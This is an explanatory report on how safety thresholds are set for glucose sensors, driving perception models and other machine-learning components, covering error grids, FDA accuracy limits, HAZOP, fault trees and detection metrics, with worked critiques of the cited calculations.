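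*Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose* (1987) introduced the Clarke error grid because most studies measured accuracy in ways that might not be clinically useful. The grid plots each reading against the true value and divides the chart into zones. Parkes and colleagues drew a second grid from a survey of specialists. The table takes the Clarke definitions from the review *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* and most of the Parkes definitions from *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia*.

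| Zone | Clarke grid | Parkes grid |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading within 20% of the true value | No effect on treatment |
| B | Larger error, but no wrong treatment | Treatment changes, with little or no effect on the patient |
| C | Unnecessary treatment | Likely to affect the patient |
| D | A dangerous high or low that looks normal | Could carry significant risk |
| E | A high that looks low, or the reverse | Could have dangerous consequences |

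The Clarke zones have abrupt borders, so a difference of 1 mg/dL can move a reading from zone A (accurate) to zone D (dangerous). If the true value is 69 mg/dL, a reading of 82 is within 20% and falls in zone A. A reading of 83 is just over 20% too high and makes a low value look normal, so it falls in zone D.

For their own grid, Parkes, Slatin and colleagues (2000), in *A new consensus error grid to evaluate the clinical significance of inaccuracies*, had 100 diabetes experts assign errors to one of five risk categories. A later grid for children with hyperinsulinism, a disorder in which the body makes too much insulin, followed the same approach, and *The hypoglycaemia error grid* describes it step by step:

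1. Specialists at the UK's centres for the disorder divided glucose values into five ranges.
2. For hypothetical mismatches between a sensor reading and a fingerprick test, they rated the risk as none, slight, moderate or severe.
3. The researchers laid out a grid from 0 to 10 mmol/L (about 180 mg/dL) in steps of 0.1 on both axes, which gave 10,000 pairs of values.
4. They plotted each specialist's ratings on the grid and calculated the mean risk for every pair.

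Averaging the specialists' ratings produces a usable map but hides disagreement. If half of them rate an error as harmless and half as severe, the mean lies between slight and moderate, which none of them chose. Averaging also treats the step from "none" to "slight" as equal to the step from "moderate" to "severe", which few clinicians would accept.

Experts have disagreed about whether one grid fits every patient. *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring* explains that Parkes and colleagues drew separate grids for type 1 and type 2 diabetes because people with type 2 can tolerate larger errors. *The surveillance error grid* (2014) reports a survey of 206 clinicians about four patient scenarios, which found that the borders were consistent regardless of diabetes type or insulin use. US clinicians differed slightly from the others, but the panel decided that the differences did not justify separate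 grids. The similar averages suggest that a single grid did not favour one group's view, though individual clinicians may still have disagreed.

A grid also applies only to the patients its raters considered. No grid exists for newborns, so *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers* used the Parkes grid for type 1 diabetes and warned that it might not reflect the accuracy newborns need.

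### The 2024 grid and what zone shares hide

The older grids were made for fingerprick meters. Many patients now wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that reports a value every few minutes, with an arrow showing the trend. In *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix*, Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues convened 89 experts to produce a grid for both kinds of device. They smoothed the borders of the 2014 grid into straight lines between five zones, A to E.

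They then compared the two grids on data from 18 meters. The new borders moved 2.6% of readings from zone A to zone B and another 2.6% from B to A. The share in zone A therefore stayed the same, although about one reading in 20 got a different rating. For a device close to an acceptance threshold, small choices about where to draw the borders could decide whether it passes.

The experts also rated errors in the trend. According to Healio's *New error grid better tailored to assess CGM accuracy* (2025), they rated greatly understating how fast glucose is rising as a high risk, and greatly overstating it as an extreme risk. A patient who sees a steep rise may take insulin they do not need.

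Manufacturers often report the combined share of readings in zones A and B, which can hide large differences between sensors. In *Accuracy of a novel calibratable real-time continuous glucose monitoring device*, a standard sensor and a version that users could calibrate both had about 99% of readings in the two zones. But only 70% of the standard sensor's readings were in zone A, compared with 88% for the calibrated one. This difference matters if errors in zone B can cause harm.

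*Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring during noncardiac surgery* found that more than 98% of readings carried low to moderate risk at each stage it tested. The mean error was 15%, and 95% of errors were expected to fall between 46% too low and 35% too high. A team that wants to use a sensor to dose insulin during surgery would also need the share of readings in each risk zone and a separate result for patients whose glucose was low.

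Developers can also use a grid as a metric for a learned model. *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a network that outputs a glucose value and a measure of its uncertainty. Alongside RMSE, the researchers looked up the risk of each error on the 2014 grid, from 0 to 4, and averaged the results:

mean risk = Σ risk(true value, predicted value) / n

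This gives harmful errors more weight, but it is still an average, so many harmless predictions can outweigh one prediction in the worst zone. The formula also uses only the predicted value, so it does not check whether the stated uncertainty is right.

### The US rule for glucose sensors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned tolerance bands into a full acceptance criterion for integrated continuous glucose monitors, which can send their readings directly to an insulin pump. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) published the rule as section 862.1355 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, but FDA had applied the classification since 2018, when it authorised Dexcom's G6 sensor. The rule is still in use, and FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) of 3 February lists it as the regulation for Dexcom's newer G7.

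The rule does not mention machine learning. The maker has to show that the readings are accurate enough, whether a learned model or a fixed formula calculates them.

The table gives the 2022 order's limits for adults. For each of the seven accuracy limits, the threshold must be exceeded by the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound, a cautious estimate that allows for the size of the study. FDA lists wrong treatment caused by inaccurate values or alerts as a risk, but it does not explain how it derived the numbers or assign a hazard to each limit, so the last column is an interpretation.

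| Sensor reading | Requirement | Hazard it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within ±15 mg/dL | Needless sugar, or a severe low that looks mild |
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 98% within ±40 mg/dL | Treating a normal or high value as a low |
| 70–180 mg/dL | More than 70% within ±15% | A wrong dose at mealtimes |
| 70–180 mg/dL | More than 99% within ±40% | A dangerous low or high that looks normal |
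| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within ±15% | Too much or too little insulin |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 99% within ±40% | A large insulin overdose |
| Whole range | More than 87% within ±20% | Poor accuracy overall |
| Below 70 mg/dL | True value never above 180 | Withholding insulin from someone who needs it |
| Above 180 mg/dL | True value never below 70 | Giving insulin to someone who is already low |
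| Rising faster than 1 mg/dL a minute | At most 1% while the true value falls faster than 2 | Overlooking an approaching low |
| Falling faster than 1 mg/dL a minute | At most 1% while the true value rises faster than 2 | Overlooking an approaching high |

An error inside the wide band can still do harm, which is why most readings also have to fall within the narrow one. Suppose a sensor shows 250 mg/dL and the patient takes enough insulin to lower their glucose by 130, aiming for 120. If the true value is 218, the error is within 15% and the patient ends up at 88, which is safe. If the true value is 180, the error is within 40%, but the patient ends up at 50, a serious low.

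The trend limits address a danger that a single reading can't show. A patient at 100 mg/dL whose glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute will reach 70 in 15 minutes. If the monitor's trend arrow points up, the patient may take insulin when they need sugar.

The rule also covers conditions that a good overall result could hide. The maker has to show that accuracy is consistent over the whole period of wear. It also has to show similar accuracy in children or justify why it needs no data on them. Gaps in the data must not prevent a connected device, such as a pump, from working as intended.

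### Why a mean relative error would not do

Makers of glucose sensors usually advertise the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), which is another name for the percentage error in the previous section. Suppose one sensor always reads 10% too high, while another is exact for 95 readings in 100 and shows three times the true value for the other five. Both have a MARD of 10%. The first meets all the accuracy limits in the FDA rule. The second can show 195 mg/dL to someone whose true value is 65, which could lead them to inject insulin when their glucose is already low.

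MARD also depends on which glucose levels the study covers. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 gives a MARD for adults of 14.2% when the sensor reads below 54 mg/dL, but 6.0% when it reads above 250. The average is about 8.9% over all 23,503 pairs of values, and about 6.6% over readings above 180. A study with few low readings would make the same sensor look better by giving less weight to the range where errors are most dangerous. Klonoff, Gabbay and colleagues (2024), in *Importance of FDA-Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitors to Ensure Accuracy*, warn that some study designs lower MARD in this way, which makes sensors hard to compare.

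In the Libre 3 data, adults met every accuracy limit, the hardest by a small margin. Children aged 6 to 17 would have failed two of them:

| Requirement (confidence bound) | Adults | Children 6–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL, within ±15 mg/dL: over 85% | 88.1% (86.2%) | 82.3% (77.5%) |
| Below 70 mg/dL, within ±40 mg/dL: over 98% | 99.2% (98.9%) | 98.1% (96.8%) |
| Whole range, within ±20%: over 87% | 91.0% (89.9%) | 90.2% (88.3%) |

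The two groups look almost equal in the last row, although the sensor was clearly less accurate for children with low readings. FDA cleared it for ages 4 and up because the numerical limits apply only to adults. For children, the agency judges whether accuracy is similar enough. This allows for cases where a strict limit would be unreasonable, but it makes the decision harder to predict. FDA also barred the Libre 3 from use with automated insulin dosing, even though it met the numerical limits.

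### What the rule leaves open

The rule groups cases by the sensor reading, which is what the patient sees when choosing a treatment. This checks whether a low reading is right, much as precision does, but not how many true lows the sensor reports. In the Libre 3 data for adults, sensor readings below 54 mg/dL were on average 6.7 mg/dL too low, but when the true value was below 54 mg/dL, the readings were on average 7.4 mg/dL too high. The second result is more worrying because it means the sensor tends to make severe lows look milder than they are.

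Suppose 70% of a patient's readings are between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and their true glucose is below 70 mg/dL 4% of the time. The rule allows almost 1% of the readings in that middle range to be wrong by more than 40%. If the true glucose was below 70 for all of these readings, they would account for about a sixth of the patient's time below 70. The FDA requires the label to give the rates of missed and false alerts, but it sets no limit on them.

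The trend limits also have an unclear denominator. "No more than 1 percent of iCGM measurements" could mean 1% of all readings or 1% of those taken while glucose is falling fast. If fast falls make up 2% of all readings, the looser interpretation would allow the sensor to show half of them as rises. These limits and the two bans on confusing high with low have no confidence bound, so a small study is less likely to find a violation.

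### Severity bands for driving models

Glucose zones are based on what clinicians know about treatment. Driving has no comparable map showing how harmful each error in a planned path would be, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tried to find severity bands in the errors themselves. They tested Alpamayo R1, a model that uses camera images to plan a path of 64 points and explains its decision in a sentence, for example that it is slowing down for the car ahead. They altered each of 1,996 real driving clips in eight ways (four strengths of image noise, two of fog, one darkening and one brightening), which gave 15,968 tests.

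For each type of situation, they found the strongest noise at which the path's average error stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. Across all clips, the limit was a noise level of 50. For stop signals and intersections, it was at least 70, the highest level they tested.

To measure severity, they compared the path planned from the altered images with the one planned from the clean images. In 34% of tests the explanation changed too, and the paths then differed by 21.8 m on average, against 4.1 m otherwise. These distances combine the differences at all 64 points, so they do not mean that the car would be 21.8 m off course. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj fitted a mixture of bell curves to the 5,443 tests with a changed explanation, six curves fitted best:

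| Band | Mean difference between paths | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | 5.3 m | 35% |
| C1 | 16.0 m | 31% |
| C2 | 29.4 m | 17% |
| C3 | 47.2 m | 11% |
| C4 | 76.0 m | 4% |
| C5 | 124.2 m | 1% |

Two alterations with similar means had different shares of tests in the worst two bands, C4 and C5. The strongest noise had a mean difference of 23.3 m and 7.5% of its tests in those bands, while brightening had a mean of 21.0 m and 4.9%. The mean for the strongest noise was only 11% higher, but its share of severe cases was 53% higher.

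The situations that tolerated the most noise did not have the mildest failures. Among tests where the explanation changed, 11.8% of those at stop signals and 8.8% of those at intersections were severe (C4 or C5), compared with 2.9% of those for lane keeping. Among all tests, whether or not the explanation changed, about 3% were severe at both stop signals and intersections, and 0.8% in lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that noise rarely hides a traffic light, but that mistaking "stop" for "go" changes the whole path. "Rarely" doesn't fit their counts for intersections, where the explanation changed in about 36% of tests, compared with 26% for lane keeping.

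They propose an acceptance rule with two conditions for each situation:

noise level ≤ the limit for that situation

share of changed-explanation tests in C4 or C5 ≤ a maximum severe share

A situation passes only if it meets both criteria, so a good average cannot compensate for severe failures. However, the rule is not ready to use, because Priyadershi and Frtunikj give no value for the maximum share of severe failures and call the 15% allowance reasonable but arbitrary. Because the allowance is a percentage, it also permits a larger increase in error where the model is already less accurate. The average error on clean images was 2.47 m at stop signals and 1.31 m in lane keeping, so the allowances were 0.37 m and 0.20 m. This difference may explain part of the higher noise limit at stop signals, but that limit is itself uncertain, since only 56% of repeated random samples of the clips reproduced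 it.

The bands show that the differences between paths cluster, but not how harmful each cluster is. Priyadershi and Frtunikj had no data on collisions or near misses and used C4 and C5 as a stand-in for severity. A large difference may only mean the car stops earlier on an empty road, while a small one may take it into the oncoming lane. To turn the bands into error zones like those for glucose, driving experts would have to judge what each error could cause in the scene where it occurred.

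## From a hazard to a required error rate

The FDA did not explain how it set its limits for glucose sensors, so an outsider cannot tell whether 85% is too strict or too lax. Engineers can avoid this problem by deriving a threshold from a hazard in steps that others can check. Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center derives one in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards an area they may not enter. A camera films the way ahead, and a neural network looks for "no entry" signs in each image. If the network detects a sign in enough images, software confirms it and a controller alerts the crew.

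### Hazard analysis and HAZOP

A hazard analysis starts from a description of the system, its functions and its surroundings. Engineers, pilots and other specialists ask how each function could fail and work out the worst credible effect. They produce a list of hazards, each with a severity rating and a tolerable rate. In the taxiing example, pilots must look out for the signs themselves, and the alert helps only if they are distracted. The analysts therefore rated a missing alert as a minor failure, for which US guidance for small aeroplanes allows one per 1,000 flight hours.

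HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is a systematic way to find such failures. Chemical engineers developed it on the theory that accidents begin when something deviates from its intended behaviour. A team takes each flow of material or data in the system and applies a set of guide words to it, such as "missing", "late" or "wrong value". For each deviation, the team records possible causes, consequences and safeguards. This is how a team might apply HAZOP to the message that a sign is ahead:

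| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No message, although there is a sign | A distracted pilot enters the area | Limit on missed signs |
| Late | The message comes too late to brake | The aircraft stops beyond the sign | Minimum detection distance |
| Unwanted | A message without a sign | Needless stops, and pilots who learn to ignore alerts | Limit on false alerts |
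| Wrong value | The message puts the sign on the wrong taxiway | An alert for a route the pilot isn't taking | Limit on position error |

Each row leads to a different safety indicator. A team that considered only missing messages would measure recall and overlook a network that detects every sign two seconds too late.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues carried out a HAZOP for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. One flow they examined runs from the object detector to the software that plans the vehicle's path. For the guide word "wrong value", they listed misclassification as a cause, and erratic navigation and collisions as consequences. Their safeguards included a minimum reliability for the classifier and a rule to keep the greatest safe distance when the classifier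 is uncertain. Safeguards can create new requirements, so the team repeats the study with these included.

A HAZOP team finds only the deviations it can imagine, and the guide words have to suit the technology. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes SHARD, a related method for computer systems that follows the data from one function to the next and prescribes more steps than HAZOP. The researchers adapted SHARD's guide words for robots.

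### Fault trees

HAZOP does not produce probabilities, so engineers calculate them with a fault tree, which has the hazard at the top and its possible causes below. They connect causes with an OR gate when any one of them is enough, and add their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. They use an AND gate when several events have to happen together, and multiply the probabilities.

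Engineers can work through a fault tree in either direction. If they know how often each part fails, they can calculate how often the hazard will occur. If they know the tolerable rate of the hazard, they can divide it among the parts to set a maximum failure rate for each.

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is valid only if the events are independent. Suppose a pilot overlooks one sign in 1,000, and the alert fails for two signs in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen for one sign in five million. But fog can hide a sign from the pilot and the camera at once. If a tenth of the failed alerts occur in fog so thick that the pilot also misses the sign, both fail for at least one sign in 50,000, which is 100 times the rate for independent failures.

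A HAZOP table doesn't convert directly into a fault tree, because one deviation can have several causes and consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore first write out chains of events, such as the one that leads from a misclassified object to a vehicle too close to a pipeline. They put the causes that start the chains at the bottom of the tree and the hazards that end them at the top. They then try different budgets for the parts until they find a combination that the parts can achieve.

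Learned components are hard to fit into this scheme. Fault trees in aviation traditionally cover random hardware failures, while engineers control software errors through a rigorous development process. A trained network's errors are not random either, because it always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai justifies including the network by noting that images arrive unpredictably, so the share it gets wrong can serve as its probability of failure. That probability changes with the mix of images.

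### The York method

AMLAS, the method that SMIRK's developers followed, has six stages. The first two set the requirements, and the other four cover data, training, verification and deployment.

In the first stage, safety engineers use the system's safety requirements and descriptions of the system, its environment and the component to write safety requirements for the component, without mentioning machine learning or any metric. In the second stage, they work with developers to turn these into requirements that a model can be tested against. Hawkins and colleagues require both performance requirements, which limit the model's errors, and robustness requirements, which list the variations in which those limits must still hold, such as different lighting or a failing sensor. Domain experts then review the result, or engineers simulate a system that only just meets the requirements and check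 whether it stays safe.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a car obeying stop signs. It starts with how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, and suggests basing this on a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this number by the number of signs the car passes in that distance gives the permitted chance of missing one sign. For example, a car that may miss one sign in 10,000 miles and passes 200 signs every 1,000 miles may miss one sign in 2,000. The frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections the car needs then determine what the detector has to achieve in each image.

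Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements for the component:

- It detects a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 m of it.
- It reports a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images.
- It places signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

They do not show the calculation behind these figures. At ten images per second, the second requirement would still allow a false stop sign detection about every ten seconds, which is safe only if the car waits for several detections before it brakes.

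Paterson and colleagues then replace all three requirements with a single requirement that the model's mean average precision be at least 0.90. This metric combines recall, precision and how well the boxes fit, but it does not guarantee the original requirements. Suppose a model detects 92% of signs with perfect boxes and no false alarms, and never finds the rest. Its average precision is about 0.92, so it passes despite failing the 95% requirement. They say that developers must show that their threshold satisfies the three original requirements, but testing those requirements directly would be simpler.

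Under the robustness requirement, mean average precision must be the same across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and sign damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. No team is likely to collect enough images of each combination, so experts have to decide which ones matter.

A detector must meet the limits on misses and false alarms at the same time in each condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) considers detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Such a detector can meet a limit on false alarms by rejecting uncertain detections, but in fog the rejected detections may include many real objects.

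### The permitted miss rate for "no entry" signs

Pai starts with a limit from an earlier fault tree for the same system, under which the component may miss signs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. He halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because an aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average. He applies the result to each taxi operation, but since he has divided by the number of signs, it works as a limit per sign.

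The time available for detection determines the number of images. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s and must detect a sign from no more than 85 m away. The pilot needs three seconds to react, during which the aircraft travels 46 m, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 m. That leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system uses 12 images in that time, about ten a second.

The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of failure:

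P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images contain the misses. The table shows the sum for two miss rates.

| Images missed | Ways | p = 0.1 | p = 0.124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 | 495 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 9 | 220 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 to 12 | 79 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
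| Total | | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

A miss rate of 12.4% per image just reaches the limit. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, so the network's recall must be at least 90%. At a 10% miss rate, the system would fail to confirm one sign in 20,000, a quarter of what the limit allows.

The required error rate depends on the formula as well as the data. The earlier work on this system reached its 19% miss rate using a different approximation and only five required detections. Under the binomial formula, with that rate and five required detections, about four signs in 10,000 would be left unconfirmed, twice Pai's limit.

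Pai also estimates how many test images a team needs to measure the miss rate accurately enough:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true miss rate, and δ is an upper limit on the chance of a larger difference. He sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and δ to 0.001, which gives 26,393 independent samples. He calls this number pessimistic, because the formula holds however the data are distributed.

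One of his other requirements is too strict if it applies to every approach to a sign. It limits the share of missed images to 18.7%, which is the permitted miss rate of 10% plus one standard deviation. With 12 images, that allows at most two misses. A network that misses images independently at the permitted rate would exceed this limit in 11% of approaches, although the system can tolerate six misses.

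Pai leaves false alerts for future work, but they affect the choice to require six detections. Requiring only five would let the network miss about 17% of images and still meet the limit. However, if the network detected a non-existent sign in 5% of images, with errors independent between images, requiring five detections instead of six would make false confirmations about 17 times as common. A complete derivation would set the number of detections using limits on both misses and false alerts.

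### When misses cluster

Misses can cluster, as with the pedestrian in the unusual coat. If the sun is behind a sign, the network may miss the sign in all 12 images.

Suppose the network misses every image in 1% of approaches, and 5% of images in the others. Its average miss rate is

0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.95%

This is well below 10%, so the network passes the recall requirement. But the system fails in at least 1% of approaches, which is 50 times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

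Recall can also make an adequate network look inadequate. A network that always misses the sign in the five most distant images and always detects it in the other seven has a miss rate of 42%. It fails the requirement, although the system confirms every sign.

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated but says he assumes independence only to set the requirements, not to verify them. When the team tests the component on real, correlated data, it must meet every requirement, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The network with the 1% blind spot would fail that test.

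This answers the counterexample well, but it reduces the role of the recall requirement. Pai argues that the requirements satisfy the safety limit by construction, because he derived them from it. That is true only if misses are independent. A recall of 90% is a useful development target, but a team has to test whole approaches to decide whether the component is safe. Twelve images from one approach also provide less evidence than 12 independent ones, so a team cannot get 26,393 independent samples by filming 2,200 approaches.

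Requirements can address clustering directly. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, suggests limiting the number of successive errors as well as the average failure rate. The right limit depends on the rest of the system. In the driving example in *The missing link* (2021), the software that tracks other road users loses an object after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive images. At ten images a second and its top speed of 40 km/h, the car travels 10 m in that time. A natural safety indicator for this car would be how often the detector misses an object in the car's path in nine consecutive images.

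### Tracing requirements for lane centering

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, derive thresholds for a car that keeps itself in the middle of a motorway lane. A network detects the lane markings, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers. The researchers link each requirement to the one above it and record the reason for the link:

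| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | Leaves its safe area with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Position error above 0.66 m for more than 143 images in a row, with a probability of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolates from earlier markings for at most 0.94 seconds |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
| Model | Mean squared position error below 0.66 m |

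They also propose a template for requirements on the component. Each requirement has to specify the metric and its limit, the operating conditions, the number of images covered, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. Specifying the number of images makes it clear whether the limit applies to one image or a long run.

The researchers start with a simple set of operating conditions, such as a sunny motorway, and add others, such as rain, until they have covered everything relevant to the model. Each requirement lists the conditions in which it must hold. Experts also record what they leave out, such as air temperature, so that others can question the omission.

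Each step of the derivation is explicit, so a reader can find the weak ones. One is the assumption about how long errors persist, which affects the accuracy threshold. If errors in successive images were independent, the model could be wrong in 86% of images and still keep the chance of 143 errors in a row below the researchers' target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shahbeigi and colleagues reject independence and assume that the probability of another error grows by a factor of 1.05 with each image in a run of errors. They calculate that the model may then be wrong in at most 2.7% of images, so its accuracy must be at least 0.973.

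That 2.7% seems to come from multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% higher than the last. These values exceed 100% from about the 75th image, so the result isn't a valid probability. The researchers then lower the threshold from 0.973 to 0.889, citing the car's other safeguards and offline validation results. They give no calculation to support this change, which allows four times as many errors.

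The position requirement has a simpler flaw. It limits the mean squared error to 0.66 m, but mean squared error is measured in square metres. If the researchers meant 0.66 m², the typical error could be 0.81 m, which is more than the 0.66 m they set out to guarantee.

Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that probabilities cannot deal with every error. They say that developers must eliminate any failure that a particular input always causes before release, and must go through the safety process again if validation finds a repeatable failure. This rule would catch the sign detector's blind spot if the tests included an approach where it occurs.

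### Estimating reliability from use

Pai and Shahbeigi's team work from the top down, starting with what the system can tolerate. Dong and colleagues also work from the bottom up, by estimating how often a finished model will fail in use. They need an operational profile, which describes how likely each kind of input is in operation. The estimate is a weighted average:

failure rate = Σ (share of inputs of kind i × error rate for kind i)

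Suppose an underwater vehicle spends 90% of its time in clear water, where its classifier is wrong 0.1% of the time, and 10% in murky water, where it is wrong 5% of the time. The classifier's overall error rate is 0.59%. At a site where the water is murky half the time, the same classifier has an error rate of 2.55%.

Dong and colleagues use much finer divisions than "clear" and "murky":

1. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
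2. They use collected data to estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in operation.
3. They test the model on random variations within each cell to estimate its error rate there.
4. They combine the results into an overall failure rate with a confidence bound.

They first tried this on a simple dataset of points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The model was wrong on 1.8% of the ordinary test set, but the method estimated its failure rate at only 0.49%. The lower figure is open to doubt because many cells contain no labelled data. For these, the method uses the label that the model itself gives most often, so it counts a cell as right even if the model gets the whole cell wrong. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption when a model performs very poorly in some regions, and suggest that people could label those cells.

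The confidence bound is also doubtful. Dong and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula gives a bound of about 0.88% with the variance they list. Either they left out a square root or the figures they list as variances are standard deviations.

The researchers tested the underwater vehicle in a simulator. There are far too many possible images to examine every cell, so they compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those and tested a random sample of cells. This makes the calculation feasible, but the profile can only be as good as the collected images. Developers often collect similar numbers of images of each object so that the model learns them all, and the images then do not reflect how often the vehicle encounters each object. Burton adds that nobody can fully know the distribution of inputs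 for a system as complex as a self-driving car, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

A failure rate also needs something to compare it with. Dong and colleagues drew a fault tree for the vehicle but set no numerical safety target. They suggest using the performance of the divers and remote operators who now do such inspections as the benchmark, but say a lack of data could prevent this and urge the industry to collect the data.

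### Thresholds from human performance

Human performance is an attractive benchmark because society already accepts it, at least from people. For cancer screening, Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting the detection and false-alarm rates by considering what human experts achieve and how closely someone checks the results.

*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) describes two ways to measure how well people detect obstacles. The first, well established in railway standards, is the human error probability, or the share of tasks a person gets wrong. The second is the distance at which a driver notices an object. Safety records would be the most realistic source of these figures, but few are public. Experiments can also provide them, and one figure from earlier research is a detection distance of 400 m for a person in a safety jacket.

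These distances are means or medians, so they describe a typical driver on a typical occasion. Suppose one system always detects a person at 400 m, while another detects 50% of people at 500 m and 49% at 400 m, and misses 1%. The second system has the higher median, but it will run people over more often. A safety benchmark needs to measure the share of people whom drivers notice too late, and estimating that share takes far more data than estimating a median.

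Matching human performance also doesn't make a system safe. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs almost 1 km to stop. A driver who notices someone 400 m ahead can sound the horn but cannot stop in time. If railways accept this limitation in drivers, they may accept it in a machine, but measurements of driver performance cannot determine how much risk to tolerate.

Human perception can also help set robustness requirements. Pai mentions research that measures how much an image can change before people stop recognising what it shows, then requires the model to recognise images under the same changes. This works for blur or darkness, which affect both people and networks, but it does not reveal changes that cause network errors yet are imperceptible to people.

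### Challenging the experts

All these methods rely on expert judgement, but at different points. The table suggests how a reviewer could test each judgement.

| Method | What experts have to judge | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Which deviations are credible | Have a second team repeat the study, then compare both lists with incident reports |
| Severity rating | Whether pilots will notice a sign without an alert | Measure how often distracted pilots overlook signs in a simulator |
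| Fault tree | Which failures are independent | Look for shared causes, such as fog |
| AMLAS | Whether a metric captures the safety requirement | Try to construct a model that passes on the metric but breaks the requirement |
| Lane-centering case | How long errors persist | Measure the length of error runs in recorded drives |
| Operational profile | How often each kind of input occurs | Compare the profile with records from operation |
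| Human benchmark | Which people to measure, and in what conditions | Repeat the measurement with tired drivers or in bad weather |

A reviewer can also recalculate a threshold under different assumptions to see which ones affect it most. Suppose experts decided that a missing alert for a "no entry" sign was much more serious than Pai's analysis assumes, and made the limit 100 times stricter. If misses were independent, the permitted miss rate per image would fall only from 12.4% to about 6%. But if the network missed either every image in an approach or none, even the original limit would permit a miss rate of only 0.02%. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on how misses cluster than on the severity rating.

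## Weighting errors by their consequences in driving

The taxiing system in the previous section looks for one kind of sign, and every sign it misses matters. A self-driving car's detector has to report every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in view, though most pose no threat. Missing a parked car 50 m away in another lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 m straight ahead. Researchers have therefore designed metrics that weight each detection error by its possible consequences, and a few have checked whether such metrics predict crashes.

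### How benchmarks score a detector

A detector outputs boxes, each with a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. To count hits, evaluators must decide how well a box has to fit. Most use intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that the predicted box P shares with the true box G by the total area the two boxes cover:

IoU = area(P ∩ G) / area(P ∪ G)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for a box that doesn't overlap the object. The IoU threshold for a hit is 0.5 in Pascal VOC, an early image benchmark, and 0.7 for cars in KITTI, a driving benchmark.

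The hits and false alarms then give the average precision for each class. Suppose a scene contains four cars. In order of confidence, the detector's boxes are a hit, a hit, a false alarm and a hit, and it never finds the fourth car. Each hit raises recall by 25 percentage points, and precision at the three hits is 100%, 100% and 75%, so the average precision is

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69

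Average precision is the same whichever car the detector missed. Mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over all classes. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) lists several versions of the calculation, which differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve, so values from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

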